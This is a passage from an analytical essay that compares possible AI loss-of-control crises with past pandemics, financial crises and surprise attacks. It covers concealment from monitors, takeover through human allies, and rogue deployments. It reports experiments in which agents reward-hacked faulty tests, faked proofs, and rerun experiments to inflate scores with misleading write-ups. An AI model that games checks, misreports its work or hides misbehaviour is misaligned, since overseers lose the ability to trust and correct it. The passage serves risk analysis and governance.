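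The best reply to Schubert came from Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably be fatal. Schubert had objected that only one of Bensinger's ten reasons for expecting catastrophe concerned how society would respond. Bensinger (2023), in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*, answered that his pessimism did not require people to be unusually passive. They might panic and ban things, and could gain 5 years or even 20, but somebody would still have to solve the technical problem. Schubert replied that anyone unsure how society will respond should also be unsure of doom. Bensinger agreed that this uncertainty was one of his main reasons for hope, but thought the response needed was too large to be likely.

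The successes support Bensinger on one point, because once people decided to act, they had a remedy that worked. Doctors knew how to isolate SARS patients, programmers knew how to correct dates, and chemists could replace CFCs. People know how to suspend an AI agent or delay a training run, but they do not yet know how to make a superintelligent system safe. Schubert's argument therefore gives good reason to expect that people will try to slow AI down, but weaker reason to expect that they will use the time successfully.

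### Four conditions for governing in a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House study (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), examines when a crisis leads to effective and lasting rules. It compares the 2008 bank rescues, the COVID-19 pandemic and WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computers' files for ransom.

WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It hit over a third of the trusts that run Britain's public hospitals and cost the health service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. A researcher stopped the attack that evening by registering a web address that the program checked before spreading. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but the attack led to very little international regulation.

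The Chatham House study concludes that the response to the 2008 financial crisis succeeded because it met four conditions: the crisis hurt all the major economies, suitable institutions already existed, people understood what was happening, and a few officials had the authority to act. It says the response to COVID-19 did not meet them because governments blamed one another, experts lost public trust, and the WHO could not enforce anything.

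The study overstates how well people understood the crisis in 2008. The Treasury learned the state of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac only weeks before taking them over. The study also draws its four conditions mainly from one success, and a single case cannot show which of them mattered. The earlier cases provide a further test of these conditions.

| Case | Shared harm | Existing institutions | Clear understanding | Concentrated authority |
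|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | Partly | Yes, the WHO's network | Partly, as scientists identified the virus five weeks after the alert | Partly, within each country |
| Ozone layer | Yes | Yes, the Vienna Convention | Partly, as scientists confirmed the cause of the hole only after the signing | No |
| Year 2000 repairs | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Long-Term Capital Management | Yes, among the lenders | Yes, the Federal Reserve | Partly | Partly, as it could summon the lenders but not compel them |

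None of these cases fully met all four conditions, so a threat can be averted without meeting them all. The Montreal Protocol became lasting law even though nobody could impose it. Existing institutions seem to be the most important condition, since three of the four cases had them and in the fourth, organisations could each solve the problem on their own. The swine flu programme of 1976 met all the conditions within the United States, which shows that they help a government act but don't help it decide whether action is needed.

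### What an AI crisis would meet

If rogue agents spread across borders as WannaCry did, they could harm both the United States and China. But each government might suspect the other of an attack, or see its rival's misfortune as a chance to get ahead, so shared harm is far from certain.

People might not understand an AI loss-of-control crisis well. After the incidents of 2026, engineers could establish what the agents had done but could not agree on why. The response to SARS suggests that people can still contain a threat they don't understand, because doctors could isolate patients before anyone had identified the virus. An AI company could likewise suspend agents before it understood their aims, provided it could find all the copies.

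A company can switch off its own agents, and a government can give orders to companies on its territory, but nobody can give orders to companies in every country. Chatham House finds no international institution well suited to managing a global AI crisis. Trump and Xi have agreed to set up a channel, but that is only a start.

A disaster might change what is politically possible. Computer Weekly reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell expects people to say "shut it down" after an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Governments would then use whatever plans they had ready. Chatham House recommends drafting agreements in advance, and points out that American officials had an amendment to the Montreal Protocol ready for years before other countries accepted it in 2016. A draft for AI could specify which incidents trigger it, who may inspect the systems involved and which agents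 companies must suspend, without committing anyone to using it.

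## Hazards that plan: where comparisons with viruses and markets fail

SARS, ozone-destroying gases and two-digit dates could not react to the people who were trying to stop them. A misaligned AI might. Hazards that can react in this way are agentic, and they have some or all of four capacities:

- Choosing the moment. A burglar waits until the family is on holiday.
- Concealing signs. He wears gloves and parks in another street.
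- Adapting to countermeasures. When the owners fit a stronger lock, he comes in through a window.
- Winning human helpers. He pays a neighbour to tell him when the house is empty.

A flood can do more damage than a burglar, but it is a non-agentic hazard because it does none of these things.

### Viruses, bankers and states

Unlike a virus, an agentic hazard behaves according to what it expects people to do. The coronavirus of 2020 spread from people who felt well, which resembles concealment, but it did so whether or not anyone was looking for it. Once scientists knew about silent transmission, they could allow for it by testing people without symptoms. New variants also got round some of the immunity people had built up, but they adapted by trial and error across a vast number of infections, a process that cannot anticipate a countermeasure nobody has used yet.

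Bankers who hide losses are a harder case. At the end of two successive quarters in 2008, Lehman Brothers used an accounting device to take about $50 billion off its balance sheet for a few days, to make its published figures look healthier. Its executives chose the moment, concealed the signs, fitted the deals to the accounting rules and found a law firm to approve them. They had all four capacities, but the crisis itself had none, because nobody was directing the run on the banks and the executives badly wanted to avoid one. A financial crisis is therefore a non-agentic hazard with agents inside it, who can hide the size of the danger but cannot control when the crisis hits.

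A state that plans an attack has all four capacities and uses them to cause the harm. Germany, which rearmed in secret, was one example. Japan in 1941 and Egypt in 1973 hid their preparations more skilfully.

An AI system could have some of these capacities without the others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face adapted to the restrictions they met, but there is no sign that they waited for a good moment to act.

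### When silence stops being reassuring

Lessons from pandemics and financial crises usually depend on warning signs increasing with the danger. More infections put more people in hospital, and more bad loans lead to more missed payments. Officials may respond late, but their evidence improves. An adversary that plans can give fewer signs as the danger gets closer, so a quiet period may mean either safety or concealment.

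In an invented example, a company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its AI agents are dangerously misaligned. Over six months, safe agents have a 10 percent chance of causing an incident that looks alarming. The chance is 80 percent for dangerous agents that cannot conceal anything and 2 percent for dangerous agents that hide nearly everything.

Six months then pass without an incident. Among 1,000 companies in this position, 800 have safe agents, and 720 of those see no incidents. If dangerous agents cannot hide incidents, only 40 of the other 200 companies see none, so the chance that a company with no incidents has dangerous agents falls to 40 in 760, or 5 percent. If dangerous agents hide nearly everything, 196 of the 200 see no incidents, and the chance is 196 in 916, or 21 percent.

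| What dangerous agents would do | Chance of danger after six quiet months | After two quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Conceal nothing | 5 percent | Less than 0.1 percent |
| Hide nearly everything | 21 percent | 26 percent |
| Either, with equal probability | 14 percent | 15 percent |

In the second row, months without incidents make the company slightly more suspicious, because agents that hide everything have cleaner records than harmless agents that sometimes blunder. Most companies would be in the third row, since they would not know whether a dangerous agent could conceal its behaviour. Six months without incidents lower their estimate of the risk a little, because they rule out dangerous agents that cannot hide what they do. Another eighteen months do not lower it further, because any remaining danger is concealed.

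Evidence the agents cannot suppress is much more informative. Suppose the company also keeps a log on separate machines that has a 50 percent chance of exposing concealing agents in each six-month period and never raises a false alarm. Two years without an alarm would then reduce the 26 percent in the second row to 2 percent.

Concealment also takes skill, so weak systems that misbehave will probably get caught. This makes incidents in early models especially informative. If incidents stop as models improve, engineers may have fixed the fault or the models may have become better at hiding it, and nobody can tell which from the number of incidents alone.

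An adversary that can plan can also exploit the delay in the defenders' response. A virus doubles at the same rate however long a government takes to act, but an attacker who knows that the defenders need two days' notice can try to give them less than one day.

### Pearl Harbor and the silent carriers

On 26 November 1941, American listening posts picked up the last radio signals they attributed to Japan's main aircraft carrier force and placed it near its home ports, when it was in fact setting out for Hawaii. According to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024), the ships then kept radio silence while stations on land sent false messages to confuse anyone listening. Japan was deliberately creating noise, whereas Roberta Wohlstetter's distinction between signals and noise usually brings to mind noise that arises by accident.

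US naval intelligence concluded that the carriers were still at home. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* uses a mathematical model to show why this was a mistake. The model assigns radio silence a probability of 80 percent if the carriers were in home waters and the same probability if they were crossing the open Pacific, so silence gave no reason to prefer one explanation to the other. It did count against the carriers being near China, where the model assigns silence a probability of only 20 percent.

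In March 1941, an American general and an admiral responsible for defending Hawaii wrote that a fast Japanese raiding force might arrive without warning from intelligence. In the months that followed, seeing no sign of such a force could therefore mean either peace or a coming attack.

The model makes Manila Bay in the Philippines by far the most likely target, and on 6 December it still puts the chance of an attack on Hawaii within a week at only 2.5 percent, so it does not show that anyone should have known where the attack would come. But it recommends an alert for Hawaii from 2 December, because the authors assumed that a missed attack there would do 100,000 times as much harm as the alert. They admit that they based these estimates of harm on their own sense of history. Even if an alert had done a thousand times more harm than they assumed, a 2.5 percent chance of attack would still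 have justified it.

Japan's deception worked partly because the Americans failed to share some warnings and misread another. According to Copple, the navy and the army in Hawaii withheld information from each other under orders to protect their sources. The army's intelligence staff never saw the navy's war warning of 27 November, or its reports that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes. About an hour before the attack, radar operators on Oahu detected a large group of aircraft. The lieutenant on duty assumed they were American bombers and told the operators to disregard them.

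Prejudice also played a part. In an article the CIA released in 1993, A. R. Northridge recalls a widespread American belief that Japanese pilots had eyesight too poor to fly or bomb well. He also describes a university professor who told an audience on 5 December that Japan would probably attack that weekend and raid Hawaii. The professor had worked this out from newspapers, without secret information. One correct forecast among many is weak evidence that the attack was predictable, but it shows that Japan had not hidden everything.

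### The attack of October 1973

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel to recover land it had occupied since 1967. They could not hide the armies gathering on Israel's borders, so they gave Israel harmless explanations for the buildup.

Egypt had held large exercises near the Suez Canal every year since the late 1960s, and Israeli analysts came to expect them. About a week before the war, Egypt called up reservists, supposedly for that year's exercise, and then announced that it had released 20,000 of them. Israel had shot down 12 Syrian aircraft on 13 September, and its intelligence service thought Syria was building up its forces because it feared another attack, according to Gat (2024), in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*.

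Israeli intelligence also relied on a set of assumptions known as the Concept, which held that Egypt would not fight until it had long-range aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter Israel from striking deep into Egypt. The director of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, therefore watched Egypt's airfields. But Egypt had judged Israel's air defences too strong and now planned to send troops across the canal, so Israel was looking for signs of a plan that Egypt had already dropped.

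The United States also had good information. In late September the CIA reported a Syrian plan to attack with at least four divisions, and said that brigade commanders already had their orders. On 4 October American intelligence still considered a major war unlikely. An official review that December called the evidence "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate" (CIA, *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, 2013). American analysts trusted Israel to know when it was in danger, and assumed that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, would not start a war he expected to lose. They had warned in May that he might do so for political reasons. But he had threatened war so often in the previous two years that they took the latest signs for another bluff.

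King Hussein of Jordan secretly visited the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, shortly before the war. Israeli newspapers reported in 1993 that he had explicitly warned her, but what he said is still in dispute, according to Brookings' *Enigma*. The clearest warning came from a well-placed Egyptian informer the night before the attack. Israel's plans assumed it would have 48 hours to call up its reserves, but it had less than one day.

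*Surprise Attack* (Betts, 1982) argues that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders disbelieve warnings, not because intelligence services fail to give them. This fits Stalin, who had abundant warning of the German invasion in 1941. It fits Israel in 1973 less well. The day before the war, five of Israel's six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but the ministers and generals who read the official assessment did not know this. The disbelief occurred inside the intelligence service, before the analysts' view could reach the leaders.

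### Why planned surprises nearly always work

Gat lists 13 twentieth-century attempts to start a war by surprise, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. He says the list is complete and that every attempt succeeded. If he is right, ordinary selection bias cannot explain why they all succeeded.

Gat considers another kind of selection but gives it too little weight. The attacker decides whether to make an attempt. If attackers go ahead only when the defender looks unready, nearly all attempts will succeed however useful alerts are, because alerts work by preventing attempts. Israel raised its readiness in the spring of 1973 and no attack came. The alert may have deterred Egypt or been unnecessary, but either way it made the next warning harder to believe.

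The Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is an exception, because American intelligence announced it in advance and was off by only two days. Gat suspects the Americans had a source inside the Russian leadership. Despite the warning, the governments of Ukraine, France and Germany thought Russia was bluffing.

### Conquest with local help

In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, and by August 1521 he had taken the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200. Afonso de Albuquerque seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, uses these conquests to argue that an AI could take over without first having more power than the rest of the world combined. The Europeans began with far less power than the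 people they defeated, but they had somewhat better technology and more experience of this kind of war, and they allied with their enemies' enemies. By Kokotajlo's count, local allies made up 98 percent of Cortés's army.

Critics replied that disease explains much of the conquerors' success. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec capital's population before it fell, and an epidemic had helped start the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo answered that disease did not help Afonso. This is a fair reply, but Afonso won only a chain of ports, and Portugal never ruled the large states behind them. Another critic argued that a conqueror has to keep troops in place to hold what he has taken, but Cortés sent armies of local soldiers against neighbouring states soon after he won.

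Kokotajlo also chose three successes. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men, hoping to repeat the conquest of Mexico, and four of them survived. A fair estimate of how often small forces win would have to include failed expeditions like his. Kokotajlo wrote that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a talk a few months later, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had read more history and had not changed his mind.

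The cases do show that a small force can gain control of a region by taking sides in its conflicts. The Tlaxcalans fought beside Cortés because they hated the Aztecs, and they did not want to found a Spanish colony. A company or government that relied on a misaligned AI to beat a rival could make the same mistake.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, raised the political version of this danger in his reply to Victoria Krakovna's comparison with COVID-19. He expected AI risk to become partisan, and a dangerous AI would then very easily find human allies to help prevent an effective response. Krakovna had hoped for more competent institutions, but Wei Dai thought these would require large reforms of democratic politics, which many people had already tried and failed to achieve.

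Japan won helpers of this kind in the 1930s. Northridge describes how Japan gave American schools beautiful publications on Japanese art and offered tourists very cheap voyages. In 1938 he sailed home from China with a party of these tourists, who knew about the massacre at Nanking but did not want to discuss it. Thousands of such travellers told their neighbours how gracious the Japanese were. American isolationists also opposed confronting Japan, but for their own reasons and without encouragement from Tokyo.

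The isolationists are the closer parallel for AI. A hospital that cannot treat patients without its software will resist a shutdown whether or not the software has tried to persuade anyone. This makes Wei Dai's prediction more plausible, because such resistance can arise without any cunning by the AI. Opposition to a shutdown is therefore not evidence that an AI is manipulating people, and officials who treated their critics as the AI's dupes would make the political conflict worse.

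### Recklessness that spreads

All of this may credit misaligned AI with too much foresight. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents of 2026, in which its models seem to have been reckless. If reckless habits spread from one AI agent to another, a contagious disease is a better model than an enemy state.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best evidence for contagion. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by cheating. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Each agent also had instructions not to use tricks to get past the tests, and to stop and explain if it could not do the task honestly.

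Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of one another's work. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent cheated. He traced the increase to one sentence saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Of the agents who then saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

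Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 percent of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated anyway. Agents evidently treat approval as permission, but they can also learn how to cheat from a rejected attempt.

The habit could carry over to a new task. Agents were given a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat in the first record, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. Most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes.

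Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. He planted one persistent cheater in each network. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But when these networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the outbreak ended by itself.

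Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In teams of six with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. If the system had already accepted the cheat, 82 percent cheated despite a warning.

About four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Behavior also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times. The results show that cheating can be highly contagious, but they don't establish a general rate for AI agents.

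Google DeepMind saw something similar without planting a cheat when it set 100 agents to work on mathematical problems. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that the theorem became trivially true. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick, and the group had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Import AI (2026) compares the result to a flash crash, in which prices collapse within minutes. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, 14 percent of the agents cheated despite instructions not to. Some of the others tried to stop the cheating but lacked the tools.

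Contagion is harder to measure outside an experiment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that the OpenAI agents that exchanged exploits on a message board had probably found the board because they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the board brought together agents that were already misbehaving, and it may have corrupted few others.

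If contagion is the right model, much of what people learned from epidemics still applies. Cheating leaves more traces as it spreads, so a quiet period is reassuring. Companies can watch for the first case, isolate the agents exposed to it and stop shared records from passing it on. Vaid recommends that a system accept only work that has passed hidden tests.

The known incidents suggest recklessness more than strategy, but they are a biased sample, because an agent that successfully concealed its misbehaviour would not be among them. An agent can also be both reckless and strategic. Vaid cites research in which AI models learned to conceal their cheating.

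### Lessons about people

In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling called Pearl Harbor "a supremely ordinary blunder" by a remarkably well-informed government (reprinted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). The army and navy in Hawaii each held part of the evidence, much as OpenAI's teams did in 2026. American analysts discounted Sadat after too many false alarms, and the swine flu affair of 1976 gave health officials a similar reason to hesitate. People fail in these ways whether the danger is a virus, a bank run or an army, so there is good reason to expect the same failures with AI.

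Lessons about how the hazard behaves are much less likely to apply to AI. Doctors who isolated SARS patients in March 2003 could count on isolation still working in June, because the virus could not find out what they were doing. Officials in 2020 could expect more testing to give a truer picture of the epidemic. Neither expectation is safe with an AI system that may know how its developers monitor it.

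Israel's best defence in 1973 was a precaution that did not rely on guessing the enemy's intentions. In the week before the war, Israeli intelligence still thought an attack unlikely, but commanders asked what would happen if Syria attacked anyway. They raised the number of tanks on the Golan Heights from 77 to 177, and Gat credits this with saving the area. Copple similarly urges military planners to act on ambiguous warnings, because they may never get an unambiguous one.

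Such readiness is hard to sustain. Israel could not keep its reserves mobilised all year, and no company can treat every AI agent as an enemy. Reforms also lose their effect. After 1973 an official commission recommended more room for dissent in Israeli intelligence, yet before October 2023 officials dismissed a copy of the Hamas attack plan as "totally imaginative". Betts warns that remedies such as appointing a devil's advocate create new problems as they solve old ones, and leaders may learn to ignore someone whose job is to disagree.

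A hospital group can still apply the Golan test to its software agents without first settling what goals the agents have. The group would list what each agent could do with its current passwords and permissions if it turned out to be hostile, and remove any access whose misuse a hospital could not survive.

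## Recovery, growth and containment: further differences

An AI system would differ from a virus, a bank run or an army even if it never planned or concealed anything. Developers can stop an AI system and experiment on it, which makes the historical cases too pessimistic a guide to AI in some respects. In other respects they are too optimistic, because the earlier crises all ended and people seldom had to rely on the hazard itself to deal with it.

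### What ended the earlier crises

An epidemic slows as more people become immune. Infection gave people some immunity to COVID-19, and vaccines did so more safely. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The virus never went away, but it became much less deadly to people who had been infected or vaccinated, and the WHO ended its emergency in May 2023.

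Central banks stopped the panic of 2008 by acting as lenders of last resort, lending to banks when nobody else would. The Federal Reserve can create as many dollars as it needs, so once it and the Treasury backed the big banks, lenders had little reason to rush to pull their money out. American output passed its earlier peak in 2011, and employment did so in 2014.

The First World War ended when Germany was exhausted, its allies had collapsed, and its sailors and workers had rebelled. The Second World War ended in Europe with Germany's defeat and occupation. Both times, German leaders could order their forces to stop fighting, and nearly all obeyed. By the mid-1950s, West Germany was producing more than it had before the Second World War.

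Loss of control might not end through immunity, surrender or exhaustion, as some historical crises did. Computers do not become immune to a misaligned AI by surviving it, although engineers can fix the flaw that let it in and distribute the fix as doctors distribute a vaccine. Nobody could surrender on behalf of thousands of copies running on different machines. Software does not tire, but it does need electricity and working chips, which people still supply. For now, people could cut off those supplies, as an army does when it besieges a town, if they were willing to switch off whatever else used the same power and machines. They would lose that option if AI systems came to run the power stations and chip factories.

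Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that disruptive changes have always eventually become governable through new norms and institutions. His examples include the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492. His argument fits what happened to Spain, but the Aztec and Inca states never recovered. He accepts that AI carries irreversible risks, as nuclear weapons do.

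### Whether people could take back control

One objection is that most losses of control would be partial or local, and people could reverse them. In the classification by Stix and colleagues, only strict loss of control is permanent. A real case might also start small. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR thought it plausible that agents at these companies had both the ability and a reason to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without anyone's knowledge. A company that found one could disconnect the machines, restore clean software and learn from the episode.

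The objection is right about cases like that, and the past crises are a reasonable guide to recovery from them. But surviving one partial loss of control does not remove the danger of a worse one. Stix and colleagues expect ordinary malfunctions to continue even if researchers solve alignment, so they think society would have to hold its vulnerability in "perennial suspension".

Avoiding a permanent crisis for decades requires a very low yearly risk. Suppose the chance of a severe crisis is 2 percent a year. If people can always rebuild, they should expect about one such crisis in 50 years. If the crisis is permanent, the chance of avoiding it for 50 years is 0.98^50, or 36 percent. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.2 percent raises that chance to 90 percent. Small, reversible failures are therefore valuable if people use them to reduce the yearly risk, as Taiwan did after SARS and South Korea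 did after MERS.

### Growth that can speed up

When only a share *s* of people are still susceptible, each infected person infects about *R* × *s* others, where *R* is the number they would infect in a population with no immunity. With an *R* of 3, the epidemic starts to shrink once two-thirds of people are immune. The coronavirus's spread also sped up as new variants emerged, but the number of people it could infect was always limited.

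AI growth will also meet limits, such as the supply of chips and electricity, but nobody knows how far off they are. In the meantime AI can speed up its own development by doing research. OpenAI published estimates of how much its agents contribute in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which appeared on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main figures:

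| Research task | Earlier share completed without human help | Latest share |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person two to four hours | 23 percent (March) | 46 percent (October) |
| Work that would take a person four to eight hours | 13 percent (March) | 35 percent (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79 percent (August to October) |
| Writing code that runs models for users | – | 25 percent (August to October) |

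OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the figures may overstate how much the agents improved. The overall gain is also limited because agents speed up some parts of research more than others. If they did half of a project instantly and the other half took as long as before, the project would go only twice as fast.

Inventing something new is much harder for AI than completing an assigned task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips to invent a better method for the later stages of training. Epoch compared the results with a recently published, human-designed method that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

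On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, or 15 percent after allowing for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments so that luck would make a useless method look better, and their write-ups misleadingly suggested success. Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper did better but still fell short of the human method. The test covers a single invention, and Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

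AI can speed up research a great deal without being able to do it alone. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The speed estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative.

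In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates what doubling the pace of AI progress would require. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Improving methods takes researchers' labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or roughly four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because the easy discoveries are made first. She calculates that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

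In the same model, however, doubling the pace of discovery again would take another fourfold increase in labour, unless the supply of chips for experiments also grew faster. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate about self-accelerating AI rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. METR's evidence also comes largely from tasks with clear answers, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that success on such tasks is a poor guide to performance in the rest of research.

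If METR's central estimate is right, AI capability at Anthropic now doubles in roughly half the time it used to. A speed-up like this could make a sound plan fail. Suppose a government needs 12 months to build an inspection service that can cope with AI up to ten times as capable as today's. If capability doubles every four months, AI will be eight times as capable as today's when the service is ready, which is within its limit. If the doubling time halves to two months, AI will be 64 times as capable, and the service won't be able to cope.

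| Months from the start | Capability if the doubling time stays at four months | Capability if it falls to two months halfway through |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 9 | 4.8 times | 8 times |
| 12 | 8 times | 23 times |

At a constant doubling time, the service is ready more than a month before AI reaches the tenfold mark. If the doubling time halves after six months, AI passes that mark in the tenth month, more than two months before the service is ready. Capability measurements are the same in both cases for the first six months, so the government would also have to track how much of the research AI is doing.

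Even a developer can be late to notice the change. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The pandemic is too optimistic an analogue in this respect, because infections would eventually have slowed even if officials had done nothing in 2020.

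### Stopping a model and testing its copies

To stop the virus in Wuhan, China had to confine 11 million people. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down the service that its models trained on, a day before it announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title as the November one, gives the details.

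The report also says that the computing power assigned to models like Astra fell by 59 percent in the week after OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August. But researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the fall, so stopping one model did little to slow the company's training as a whole. This hardly matters if the danger lies in a particular model, but if it lies in the general pace of AI, developers would have to limit the total computing power they use for training.

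Developers can also run experiments that epidemiologists cannot. Nobody can rerun March 2020 with an earlier lockdown to see how many lives it would have saved, but an AI developer can start a thousand copies of a model from the same point and change one thing. If none of them does anything harmful, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of harm in that situation is below about 0.3 percent. That is a weak guarantee for an agent that performs a million tasks a day, since it could still do harm up to about 3,000 times a day. It also assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

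Developers can also read a model's written reasoning for clues about its behaviour. In Epoch's test, the reasoning showed that both models recognised that repeating the experiments would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating them "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye still could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. So as long as a developer holds the only copies of a model, people have a better chance of containing it than the historical cases suggest.

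### Models that anyone can download

Developers give up that control when they release a model's weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose trained weights anyone can download and run. Stopping the original training run does not affect downloaded copies, and anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

The best downloadable models are a few months behind the leading closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long downloadable models took to match the closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December the best, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead used METR's measurements of task length and put the gap at about 4.4 months.

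So if a newly released closed model turned out to have a dangerous ability, governments might have three or four months before anyone could download something similar. That is longer than the White House took to obtain its voluntary accord after the Hugging Face breach, but the European Union had not opened a formal investigation after four and a half months. Three or four months is also much less time than scientists needed to produce a COVID-19 vaccine.

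The gap could be wider than these figures suggest, because AI companies have stronger models that they have not released, according to a comment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company that found the danger before release could give everyone more warning. Average scores may also hide a longer or shorter lag in the skill that matters. The largest models need expensive chips, so many more people can download one than can run it. Governments could still try to prevent such releases, but Mozilla says the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

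### Relying on AI to respond

People responding to an AI loss of control may depend on the systems they are trying to contain, which was not true of doctors and the virus in 2020. The closest precedent is the 2008 financial crisis. The US government needed the banks to keep payments moving and relied on JPMorgan Chase to take over Bear Stearns, so officials could not simply close the institutions that had caused the trouble.

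AI developers already rely on AI for the work they would have to do in a crisis. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing the equivalent of 3.1 working days for every day its researchers worked. Attendance fell at several teams' sessions for helping colleagues with failed experiments, and one team stopped holding them. In a survey that posed a hypothetical choice, the median researcher would rather have lost 40 percent of the team's staff than its coding agents, according to EconoTimes. Companies would therefore find it hard to switch off their agents even if they had no financial stake in continuing.

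Suppose agents do 80 percent of a security team's work, and the team has to switch them off because it no longer trusts them. Working at their usual pace, the remaining people would need ten weeks for a repair that would have taken two. If the team keeps the agents running, it has to check their work for the kind of misleading claims that Epoch found, which uses up some of the time the agents save.

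AI could also make the response much better. OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher will also do safety research. Agents could search millions of records for signs of misbehaviour faster than any human team. A company could prepare for emergencies by keeping an older, well-tested model on separate machines. This model would be slower than the newest agents, but it would let the team avoid relying on a suspect system without having to work entirely by hand.
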